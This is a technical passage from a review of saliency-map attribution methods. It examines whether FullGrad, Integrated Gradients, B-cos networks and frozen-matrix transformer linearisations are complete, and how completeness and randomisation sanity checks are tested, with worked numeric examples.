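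Their remedy, LibraGrad, changes the backward pass that computes the derivatives. For example, it treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the derivatives at certain products. This reduced the average error to 0.0, but the altered derivatives no longer measure sensitivity. For x · x at x = 3, the true slope is 6. LibraGrad halves it to 3, which multiplied by x gives the correct output of 9. The implicit-bias approach would keep the slope of 6, which multiplied by x gives 18, and add a remainder of −9.

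### One function with different bias-gradients

The formulas x and ReLU(x + 5) − ReLU(−x − 5) − 5 give the same result for every x. At x = 3, both have a gradient of 1 and a region constant of 0. The first has no biases, while the biases in the second contribute 5, 0 and −5, which add up to that constant. Replacing 5 with 1,000 throughout changes the contributions to 1,000, 0 and −1,000 without changing the function.

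Full-gradients therefore lack implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. This also means that bias-gradients meet only half of the definition of weak dependence. They are constant within a region, which is all that Srinivas and Fleuret prove, but they depend on more than the region's weights and constant. The smaller set, made up of the gradient and one constant, meets the whole definition.

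Someone who wants an explanation to encode a network's computation might accept this, since the two formulas go through different steps, and it can be useful to distinguish networks that reach the same answer in different ways. But the choice between 5 and 1,000 doesn't reflect a meaningful difference of that kind, and a reader who took the scores to measure how important neurons are would get a very different impression from each number.

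Srinivas and Fleuret also claim that full-gradients change with a parameter if and only if the output does. The "if" direction follows from completeness. If changing a parameter changes the output at x, the explanation must change too, or the decoder would return the old output. This is why full-gradients, unlike the gradient, change with the output bias. The "only if" direction is false. For the network wx at x = 0, changing w changes the gradient, which is w, but the output stays 0.

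### Passing biases back to the features

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, also wanted to include the biases, but they assign them to the input features. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, starts at the output. At each layer it divides the bias among the layer's inputs, combines the shares with the bias of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the features. In slides about the paper, Sekhon (2019) gives the goal as a list β with one score per feature, such that

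Σ βₚ = b,

where b is the constant of the linear region.

The gradient and β together form a complete set of two maps. The decoder computes w · x and adds the scores in β. Both maps have the shape of the input, so together they contain 2D numbers, which is more than the smallest complete set contains but usually far fewer than full-gradients contain.

In the example with two hidden units, each unit receives only one feature, so the division is obvious. At (1.5, 0.5), x₁ receives the whole −2 and β is (−2, 0). Adding these scores to gradient × input gives 2.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, which are exactly the parts of the output that depend on each feature. (At this point one has a single map that is additively complete, much like LRP with the biases' share redistributed.)

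When a unit receives several features, the network doesn't determine how to divide the unit's bias among them. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (3, 1), an equal division gives each feature −0.5, while a division in proportion to each feature's contribution gives −0.75 and −0.25. Unlike the equal shares, the proportional shares change with x within a region. Full-gradients avoid this choice by attributing each bias's contribution to its own unit, so the explanation isn't entirely in terms of the input.

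### FullGrad and what it loses

A large image network has too many bias-gradients for anyone to look at, so Srinivas and Fleuret also combine them into a single picture, called FullGrad:

S(x) = ψ(∇ₓf ⊙ x) + Σₗ Σ_c ψ(fᵇ(x)ₗ,c).

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel's derivative is multiplied by the pixel's value. The term fᵇ(x)ₗ,c is the map of bias-gradients for channel c of convolutional layer l. The function ψ prepares each map for viewing by taking absolute values, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarging it to the size of the image.

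The entries would add up to the output if ψ were omitted and every bias included. Sarpong and Commey omit ψ from their formula for FullGrad, which may be why they call it exactly complete. But their formula also adds each layer's total bias contribution to every feature. For the example at (1.5, 0.5), this gives scores of 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2 instead of 4.

Taking absolute values loses the signs. At x = 3, the network x + 1 has parts 3 and 1, and the network x − 1 has parts 3 and −1. With absolute values, both have parts 3 and 1, but their outputs are 4 and 2, so no decoder can recover the output from these parts.

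Keeping the signs causes a different problem, which a reviewer illustrated with 10 − ReLU(b − x). Let b = 5 and x = 3. Raising x raises the output. In the decomposition, x contributes 3 and the inner bias contributes −5. A picture that adds both contributions at the same pixel shows −2 there, as if x had lowered the output. Srinivas and Fleuret found that keeping the signs worked better on one of their tests and worse on others, and they advise choosing ψ to suit the task.

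Rescaling discards each map's magnitude, so f and 2f get the same picture. It also gives every channel a similar weight, whether its biases supply a hundredth of the output or most of it. Grabska-Barwińska notes that layers with coarser maps usually have more channels, so FullGrad overemphasises its coarsest maps.

Absolute values also make the picture depend on how the network is written. A reviewer asked whether merging each batch normalisation layer with the convolution before it would change the explanation. Suppose the convolution has a bias of 4 and the next layer computes 0.5z − 2, as in the example above. If the gradient of the output with respect to that layer is 1, the separate biases contribute 2 and −2, and the merged bias contributes 0. The total is the same, so the full-gradients still recover the output. In FullGrad, however, the separate biases each add a map to the picture,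 while the merged bias adds nothing.

Enlarging the maps changes their totals. If a map has a single entry of 2 and ψ stretches it over four pixels, it adds 8 to the sum instead of 2. One could correct for this in each map separately, but not after FullGrad has added maps of different original sizes.

The last loss occurs before ψ is applied, when FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers because these layers have no spatial arrangement. In most image classifiers, the final layer is fully connected and its bias is the output bias, so the networks f and f + 1 get the same picture whatever ψ does. Srinivas and Fleuret criticise the gradient because it doesn't change when the output bias is randomised, but FullGrad has the same fault in these networks.

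*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* mentions the enlargement and the omitted biases as departures from completeness, but the absolute values and the rescaling alone would destroy completeness. The automatic check in Idiap's code tests the full-gradients before any of these steps, so a network can pass even though its FullGrad picture doesn't determine the output.

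## Networks for which a single map is enough

The proof that no continuous map can be both complete and locally constant depends on each linear region having a constant as well as D weights. In a ReLU network without biases, that constant is always zero, so the gradient, which lists the weights, is enough to recover the output:

f(x) = ∇ₓf(x) · x.

Srinivas and Fleuret derived full-gradients from this formula. It holds because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, a property called homogeneity of degree 1.

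The following network has two hidden units and no biases:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

| Point | Units that are on | Gradient | Gradient × input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | both | (3, −1) | 9 and −1 | 8 |
| (6, 2) | both | (3, −1) | 18 and −2 | 16 |
| (1, 3) | second only | (1, 1) | 1 and 3 | 4 |

The first two points lie in the same region and have the same gradient, yet the gradient gives the right output for both. The functions f and f + 1 showed that the gradient is incomplete in general, but that counterexample doesn't apply here. A network without biases outputs 0 when every input is 0, so f and f + 1 can't both be such networks.

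In this example, the boundaries between regions are the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂, which both pass through the origin. Region boundaries pass through the origin in every bias-free ReLU network, because multiplying an input by a positive number never switches a unit on or off. The line from zero to any input therefore stays inside one region, where the gradient is constant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradient along that line, so it gives the same scores as gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey list a similar equivalence between gradient × input and a common form of LRP on these networks.

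Even when attribution methods agree, their scores may not fully describe each input's contribution. Integrated Gradients attributed the whole output of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) to x₁. This function equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which needs no biases, so gradient × input also gives x₂ a score of zero. Yet setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Training without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used this equivalence to speed up training with attribution priors. These are penalties on the saliency map itself, for instance to discourage a network from relying on a feature it should ignore. Training with them requires a new map at every step, and Integrated Gradients needs roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, but one is enough in a bias-free network.

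More generally, if multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by kⁿ, with n at least 1, then each feature's Integrated Gradients score is its gradient × input score divided by n. For example, the product x₁x₂ has n = 2. At (1, 1) both gradient × input scores are 1, so both Integrated Gradients scores are ½.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, gradient × input differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. In the bias-free networks, the difference was at most 1.2%, which came from approximating the integral in a finite number of steps.

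The bias-free network saved a lot of time. In a test with medical survey data, a rival method, Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, needed about 32 gradient calculations per example to match the network's accuracy. With more than 32, it was slightly more accurate, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to their own method's fixed baseline and lack of biases. On a large image network, 32 calculations made each training step about 130 times slower.

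Homogeneity also affects a network's accuracy on low-contrast images. Reducing the contrast of the photographs sharply lowered the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet, an early image network, but had no effect on the bias-free version, because multiplying that version's input by 0.3 multiplies every class score by 0.3 and the highest score stays the highest. The drawback is that the bias-free network can't switch its answer to "nothing there" when an image becomes so faint that this would be the better answer.

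Some networks cannot be converted by deleting biases. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored average, which acts as a bias, so Hesse and colleagues used a ResNet-50 variant without normalisation layers.

### B-cos networks

A gradient that recovers the output exactly can still look like noise. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, therefore changed the units themselves, so that training would produce weights that resemble the patterns they detect. A B-cos unit computes

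(ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the unit's list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights. When B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. When B is larger, the extra factor shrinks the output unless the input and weights are well aligned. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With B = 2, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in exactly the same direction and give the maximum output of 5. Weights of (1, 0) give a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 1.8.

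One can treat the cosine factor as part of the weights. In the second case, the unit multiplies the input by 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), which again gives 1.8. Doing this in every layer and multiplying the results together produces a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, with

f(x) = W(x) x.

Recovery is exact by construction. The row of W(x) for a class is the explanation of that class's score.

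However, W(x) is not the gradient, because the cosine also depends on x. For the unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the gradient is about (0.98, −0.29), whereas W(x) is (0.6, 0). Both recover the output of 1.8 when multiplied by the input, since the unit is homogeneous. Raising x₂ from 4 to 5 turns the input further from the weights and lowers the output to about 1.54. The gradient's negative entry for x₂ correctly indicates this fall, while W(x) gives x₂ a weight of zero. W(x) also changes continuously with the input, so B-cos networks with B above 1 have a complete map that is not locally constant.

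*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to language models that classify text. They started from pretrained models such as BERT and removed every bias, including those in attention and layer normalisation. They then replaced the weighted sums with B-cos units and trained the resulting model on the task. A word's score is its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) multiplied by the corresponding part of W(x).

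The table gives the accuracy of each modified network beside that of its ordinary counterpart. Top-5 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the correct label scores highest.

| Source | Network | Test | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | AlexNet | ImageNet, top-5 | 79.2% | 78.5% |
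| Hesse and colleagues | VGG16 | ImageNet, top-5 | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant | ImageNet, top-5 | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Böhle and colleagues | VGG-11 | ImageNet, top-1 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Böhle and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ImageNet, top-1 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Böhle and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, top-1 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Böhle and colleagues | InceptionNet | ImageNet, top-1 | 77.3% | 75.4% |
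| Wang and colleagues | BERT | film reviews | 94.1% | 89.9% |

More training can recover some of these losses. Longer training raised the B-cos DenseNet's accuracy to 74.4%, and 20 rounds of extra pretraining on unlabelled text raised BERT's to 91.8%. On two other text tasks, BERT lost only about 1 point. B-cos units made the image networks up to 60% slower to train and run.

Accuracy doesn't measure every drawback of B-cos models. In a hate-speech dataset, about 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" had the positive label. An ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, while the B-cos model gave it to 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong alignment pressure can amplify spurious associations, although they expect clearer explanations to make such associations easier to find.

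### Freezing the nonlinear parts of a transformer

Many recent language models have no biases in their linear layers, but their gradients still don't recover the output. This is because two standard components of transformers keep them from being homogeneous of degree 1.

Normalisation breaks completeness because it makes gradient × input close to zero, a problem that LibraGrad also corrects. For example, x/|x| equals 1 for every positive x, so its gradient is 0 and gradient × input is exactly 0. Attention replaces each word's activations with a weighted average of values computed from the words around it, and the weights depend on those words too. The gradient therefore has one part that passes through the values and another through the weights, and the second part stops the attributions from adding up to the output.

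Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified these two failures of conservation in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). They repaired both by treating the attention weights and the normalising divisor as constants on the backward pass. For x/|x| at x = 2, holding the divisor constant gives a slope of ½, and ½ · 2 gives the correct output of 1.

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden applies the same idea to whole language models, including activation functions such as Swish, x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. Golden holds σ(x) at its value from the forward pass and lets only the first x vary. Every component then has the form A(x) · x, with A(x) frozen, and the derivatives of the whole model form one matrix for each input token (a word or word fragment). Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output, which is the embedding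 it predicts for the next token.

The method doesn't change the model's weights or predictions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, its result matched the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. Without freezing, the same calculation gave results far from the output. The method has to compute new matrices for each text, which took about 20 seconds for an eight-token text on the largest of these models.

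The matrices are too big to read directly. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. But a few directions account for most of their effect, and Golden translates those directions back into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model's most likely next word was "most". The main input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions to "most" and "first".

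### What a frozen matrix says about nearby inputs

A frozen matrix reproduces the output at one input, but it doesn't describe how the output changes. For Swish at x = −2, σ(x) is about 0.119, so the output is 0.119 · (−2) = −0.238, and the frozen slope is 0.119. Although this slope is positive, raising x to −1.9 lowers the output to about −0.247, because σ(x) grows as x rises and multiplies a negative number. The true slope at x = −2 is −0.091, which correctly predicts the fall, but multiplying it by −2 gives 0.18, which isn't the output.

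For a bias-free ReLU network, the gradient both describes the effect of small input changes and recovers the output. For a transformer, the gradient does only the first, and recovering the output takes the frozen matrix. Golden's paper was originally titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), but "locally" was too strong because, according to the paper's own discussion, the matrix is very different a short distance away. The revised version calls the mapping "pointwise" linear.

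Golden adds that nearby embeddings may not matter much, because real text only uses the embeddings of actual tokens. This is a fair reply to an objection about tiny changes, but the old matrix still can't be used to predict what would happen if one word replaced another, because the replacement also changes the frozen terms.

More than one choice of what to freeze can give exact recovery. The product x₁x₂ outputs 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives the map (0, 2), freezing x₂ gives (3, 0), and halving the gradient, as LibraGrad does, gives (1.5, 1). All three recover 6 when multiplied by the input, but the first credits only x₂ and the second only x₁. Gated layers and attention in language models both contain products of this kind. Since Golden freezes the attention weights, a word gets no credit for its effect on how much attention another word receives, even if the prediction depended on it.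 An error of 10⁻¹³ is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but a different division of credit could give the same error.

### Where the constant goes

A network without biases can still depend on a constant introduced when its input is prepared. Image preprocessing usually subtracts an average from each pixel value. Suppose p is a raw pixel value and the network receives x = 4p − 2. The bias-free network 3x is complete in terms of x, but in terms of p it computes 12p − 6, and its gradient of 12 no longer determines the output. The subtraction also sets the baseline, because an input of zero now represents average brightness instead of black.

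The encoding of colours in B-cos networks has a similar effect. A black pixel would normally be a list of zeros and could contribute nothing to the output, so Böhle and colleagues give each pixel six channels: red, green and blue, and 1 minus each of them. Every pair of channels adds up to 1, which lets a weighted sum reproduce a bias. With the channels x and 1 − x, for example,

12x + 10(1 − x) = 2x + 10.

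The map (12, 10) is complete, but it has two scores for one original feature. The encoding adds the extra number that the impossibility proof shows is necessary. Böhle and colleagues also add an explicit bias to the class scores, outside the network, before converting them to probabilities. W(x) therefore recovers the scores, but recovering the probabilities also requires that bias.

Most language models add a marker token at the start of every text, and BERT also adds one at the end. A marker's embedding is the same in every text, so it can act as the extra input, fixed at 1, that Srinivas and Fleuret used to represent a bias. The hate-speech data suggest that this happens in practice. About 60% of the examples had the positive label, and the B-cos model with B = 2.5 both overpredicted that label and gave higher scores to the markers. A bias on the output unit would ordinarily encode such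 a preference. Wang and colleagues interpret the effect as overfitting to the label distribution, and they didn't see it in balanced datasets.

Word order raises the same problem. Some transformers add to each word's embedding a vector that depends only on the word's position. If an explanation scores only the word, it leaves out the position's share, and the scores no longer add up to the output. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues criticized earlier LRP methods for transformers for this in *Revisiting LRP* (2025). They treat each input as a pair of word and position, and give rules for passing relevance back to both.

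In all these cases the constant receives a score, which is an improvement on a gradient that omits it. But a high score for a dark pixel or an opening marker may reflect the network's default answer more than anything in the image or text. This is the main risk for ReLU networks, because their map stays the same within each region. B-cos networks and transformers have a second problem, which removing biases can't fix. Their matrices change with every input, and a map frozen at one input leaves out the rule that determines them.

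## How completeness is tested

Golden tested the frozen matrices by rebuilding the model's output from them and measuring the error. Such a test can support a claim of completeness but can't prove it, because the definition covers every network and every input, while an experiment covers only a few. Two networks with the same map but different outputs at the same input would disprove the claim, because no decoder could recover both outputs. A map can do well on some of the best-known tests of saliency maps without being complete, because those tests measure other properties, such as whether the map ranks the features in the right order or looks different when the network changes.

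### Adding up the scores

For additive methods, the usual test is to add the scores and compare the total with the change in output from the baseline. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, define the completeness error as

|Σ aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′))|,

where aᵢ is the computed score of feature i. For Integrated Gradients this should be zero. But the method averages the derivative along the line from the baseline to the input, and a program can only evaluate it at a limited number of points, or steps. Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness error equals the error that this approximation introduces into the total.

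For example, f(x) = x² rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Its slope, 2x, averages 1.25 over four steps at ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, so the score is 1.25 and the error is 0.25. With eight steps the error is 0.125, and each further doubling of the steps halves it again. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts the method to features that influence one another, reports that the error shrinks at about the same rate on artificial data with 100 features.

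In a ReLU network the slope jumps, so the error falls less evenly as the number of steps grows. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the score should be 2. The computed score is 2.25 with four or eight steps and 2.06 with sixteen.

Two papers from late 2026 report the error for large networks. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide a network's output among paths, each running from one input feature to the output through one unit per layer. The scores of all the paths from a pixel add up to its Integrated Gradients score. They applied the method to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, and used it to explain forecasts of single variables at single places.

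| Source | What the network predicted | Steps | Error as a share of the change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | pill bottle (mean of 50 images) | 128 | 1.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | pill bottle | 256 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | pill bottle | 512 | 0.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | convertible (mean of 50 images) | 512 | 1.1% |
| Lucatelli and colleagues | the 50 least accurate forecasts (median) | 4 | 4% |
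| Lucatelli and colleagues | rainfall during Hurricane Laura | 4 | 1.2% |
| Lucatelli and colleagues | rainfall during Hurricane Laura | 64 | 0.01% |

The number of steps needed depends on the network and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed 5% as the largest acceptable error. Lucatelli and colleagues use four steps by default to keep their tool fast, but the error for some forecasts then exceeds that limit, so they recommend eight steps to users with a graphics processor. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a language model, used 512 steps for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

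One can also design the network so that the error disappears. Feng and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a graph neural network (a network for data made of linked nodes, such as molecules) with the function z + θz², where θ is a trained parameter, which makes the output a polynomial in the input features. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, an integration rule, is exact for polynomials if it uses enough well-chosen points. For x², one point in the middle of the line is enough, because the slope there is 1, which is the correct score. For Feng and colleagues' network of four blocks, eight points reduced the error to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. On five datasets, the polynomial networks' accuracy was within one percentage point of that of ordinary networks.

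### What a small error does and does not establish

The completeness error measures only the total, so mistakes in individual scores can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct scores are 1 and −1. Four steps give 1.25 and −1.25, each off by 0.25, but both pairs sum to 0, so the completeness error is 0.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in a network that recognises handwritten digits. With eight steps, the sum over all paths was already within 1% of the change in output. Yet on 179 of 1,012 images, every path through the neuron they were studying scored exactly zero, because none of the eight steps fell where that neuron was active. With sixteen steps, this happened on 38 images. They therefore also compared each path's score with its value at 512 steps. Lucatelli and colleagues compared every map with one computed from twice as many steps. Their maps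 hardly changed after four steps, even though the total was sometimes still more than 5% off.

A map whose attributions add up more accurately to the network's output may not be more useful. When Feng and colleagues applied ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 steps to their polynomial networks, it found the nodes that a prediction depended on almost as well as the exact version did.

Some errors come from the method itself and don't shrink with more steps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses a variant that weights some parts of the line more than others. If the weight rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, the score for x² at x = 1 is 4/3 instead of 1. In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) separates this structural error from numerical error. Fanale's method combines Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, and its scores for a product of d features add up to only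 1/d of the true value. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the scores add up to ½, while the output changes by 1.

At the other extreme, some methods can't fail the test. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability of a language model's next token among the model's layers. The method reads off a probability at each step between one layer's state and the next, and adds up the changes. The intermediate values cancel, so each layer's score is the probability after that layer minus the probability after the previous one. The total is exact whether the method uses 4 steps or 64. Nguyen points out that an exact total confirms the calculation but not that the layer identified as decisive really is, and proposes testing that by disabling layers.

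The residual is therefore best used to check whether a method already proved complete has programming errors or uses too few steps. A large residual shows that a map's scores don't add up to the output, but the map may still be complete, because another decoder could recover the output. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient's scores don't add up to the output, but multiplying each score by its feature's value and then adding the products recovers it exactly.

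### Training a reader

When no formula for the decoder is available, researchers can train one. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes two ways to measure the requirement that an explanation alone should be enough to predict the outcome. One is to train another model on the explanations and see how much of the original model's performance it retains. Researchers have used this technique mainly for concept scores. The other is to collect inputs with the same or nearly the same explanation and count how many share a prediction.

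In *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), a classifier labels a text, an explainer selects a few of its words, and a "layperson" has to work out the label from those words. The explainer's score is the share of texts for which the layperson's label matches the classifier's. In the text classification experiments, the layperson was a trained linear model that received the words without their order, and in other experiments it was a human. Attention-based explainers did better than those based on gradients or on erasing words.

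The result of such a test depends on what the reader can compute, so a reader's failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the map. For networks of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is complete, but the decoder has to multiply each weight by its feature. A linear reader that receives the two weights and the two features fails because it can only take a weighted sum of these four numbers. A reader with hidden layers can learn to multiply, at least approximately. The map that interleaves the digits of a weight and a constant is also complete, but it is even harder to decode because a trained network would have great difficulty separating the digits.

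Success can also be misleading. If the reader receives the input as well as the map, as the definition of completeness allows, a powerful reader can learn to imitate the network and ignore the map. For the network 2x + 10, it can learn the formula from examples and do as well with a map of zeros as with the gradient. This is the objection that φ could be a copy of f, except that here the copy is learned. Withholding the input prevents this but makes the test stricter than completeness, because the gradient of a network without biases is complete only when combined with the input. Even without the input, a reader can learn a code that an explainer has hidden in its choice of features.

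A better test of completeness would train one reader on many networks and test it on new ones. Suppose half the networks compute 2x + 9 and the other half 2x + 11. A reader given the gradient and the input would receive the same numbers for both kinds. Its best answer would be 2x + 10, which is always wrong by 1, and increasing its capacity would not help. Given full-gradients, the same reader could add the bias and reduce its error to zero. In Treviso and Martins's game, by contrast, each layperson learns from the explanations of a single classifier and has to recover only the label.

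A simple reader is still a reasonable choice for Treviso and Martins, who wanted to measure how well an explanation communicates. An explanation that only a large network can decode doesn't communicate much to a person. But their score depends on both the explainer and the reader, so a fair comparison of two explainers must use the same reader, and a different reader could reverse their ranking.

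Artificial data avoid part of this problem because researchers know in advance what information a classifier needs. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) used datasets whose labels follow from combinations of AND and OR. None of the saliency methods it tested consistently captured all the relevant information, although Integrated Gradients was among the three best.

A saliency map can be ambiguous even when its scores add up exactly to the network's output. For inputs of 0 or 1, the function x₁x₂ computes AND, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ computes OR. At (1, 1), both functions output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½. The two maps are identical, so a reader can't tell from them whether both features were necessary, as in AND, or either one was enough, as in OR.

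### Changing a parameter

If changing a parameter alters the output at x but not the map at x, the map can't be complete. Srinivas and Fleuret apply this reasoning to w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. They note that small changes in b₀ and changes of any size in b₁ don't affect the gradient. The table starts from w₀ = 1, b₀ = 4, w₁ = 2 and b₁ = 2, and changes one parameter at a time. The input is 3, and Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of 0. The last column lists the input-gradient, then the bias-gradients of b₀ and b₁.

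| Change | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Full-gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2, 8, 2 |
| b₁ from 2 to 3 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 2, 8, 3 |
| b₀ from 4 to 5 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 2, 10, 2 |
| b₀ from 4 to −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2, −4, 2 |
| b₀ from 4 to −5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| w₁ from 2 to 3 | 23 | 3 | 9 | 3, 12, 2 |

The gradient is the same in the first four rows, though the output ranges from 4 to 18. At x = 3, the gradient changes only when b₀ drops below −3 and the hidden unit switches off. The Integrated Gradients score changes a little earlier, as soon as the bend in the function lies between the baseline and the input. Its first three scores are equal because those networks have the same difference in output, f(3) − f(0) = 6. These three rows therefore count against the method's completeness, but are consistent with completeness with a baseline. Full-gradients differ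 in every row.

A map that responds to every parameter may still be incomplete. For instance, a method could give x the score w₀ + w₁ + b₀ + b₁, which changes whenever any one parameter does. Raising b₀ by 1 and lowering b₁ by 1 leaves this score the same but changes the output at x = 3 from 16 to 17.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests with much larger changes, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) summarise in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of properties that researchers want from explanations. In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or progressively from the output back to the input. In the other, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels. In both tests, they compared the new maps with the originals using correlations and a measure of image similarity,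 and a good map should change a great deal.

According to Subhash and colleagues, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM responded strongly to the shuffled labels, while the maps from guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were visually ambiguous and could mislead someone who didn't know about the shuffling. Yet SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are incomplete even with a baseline, whereas Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are complete with one.

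The two verdicts differ because the randomisation tests measure how similar two maps look. On a handwritten digit with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network will both show the outline of the digit. The totals of the two maps still differ by exactly as much as the networks' changes in output from baseline to digit. Adebayo and colleagues suspected a similar cause, that the input dominates when a method multiplies it by the gradient. The resemblance is a drawback for anyone looking at the heatmap, but it isn't a failure of completeness.

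In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined eight methods that pass scores backwards through the network by modified rules, including LRP, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. All except DeepLIFT showed a different kind of insensitivity, producing maps that were practically independent of the later layers' parameters. They attribute this to rules that pass on only positive shares, which make scores more alike with each layer.

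For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score to the unit directly before it and one third to the other unit in that earlier layer.

- A score of 27 that starts on the first unit becomes 18 and 9, then 15 and 12, then 14 and 13.
- A score of 27 that starts on the second unit becomes 9 and 18, then 12 and 15, then 13 and 14.

After three layers, where the score started hardly affects the pattern, so the later layers have almost no influence on it. The total is still 27, so if 27 was the network's output, adding the scores recovers it and the map is additively complete. Sixt and colleagues compared maps by cosine similarity, which depends only on the pattern, not the total. Rescaling a heatmap for display also removes the total. So a map's total can depend on the later layers, as completeness requires, while a viewer learns almost nothing about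 those layers from the map.

Later research has weakened the case for using randomisation to accept or reject methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative maps resembling random noise score well because they differ every time. They also showed that when only the upper layers are randomised, strongly active channels in the lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output. An accurate map should then change only partly, so a partial change isn't evidence against it.

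Lucatelli and colleagues therefore included control comparisons in the tests of their weather model, following a 2024 reappraisal by Hedström and colleagues. They randomised all the weights with five seeds. The Integrated Gradients maps for the trained and randomised models were less alike than the maps for two randomised models, and they had almost no correlation with the input. The method did better here than earlier results on images suggested, perhaps because weather data have no equivalent of a large black background. Gradient × input also did well, although it is not complete, even with a baseline.

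### FullGrad's experiments on photographs

Srinivas and Fleuret tested their method mainly by removing pixels. They tested FullGrad, the single picture, which isn't complete, so the results can't be evidence about completeness. The results depend only on how the picture ranks the pixels. Squaring every score would give exactly the same results, since all of FullGrad's scores are positive or zero.

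The standard test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the output changes. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried this on ImageNet photographs, several saliency methods did about as well as removing pixels at random. Black pixels scattered over a photograph create sharp edges, which disrupt the network's output whether or not the removed pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2017, noting that a score may drop only because no such image appeared in training. They turned to axioms because they had found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a bad model or a bad attribution method.

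Srinivas and Fleuret removed the lowest-scoring pixels instead, replacing a given percentage of them with black, and measured the relative change in the output for the network's top class. A smaller change is better because it means the low-scoring pixels were unimportant. Using VGG-16 with batch normalisation, they compared FullGrad with baselines including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and random removal. Removing pixels according to FullGrad's scores changed the output least.

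This reduces the problem of artificial edges but does not eliminate it. FullGrad's map is fairly smooth, so its lowest-scoring pixels probably form connected patches of background, while those of a noisy gradient map are scattered. Blackening one patch creates fewer edges than blackening the same number of separate pixels, so some of FullGrad's advantage may come from its smoothness.

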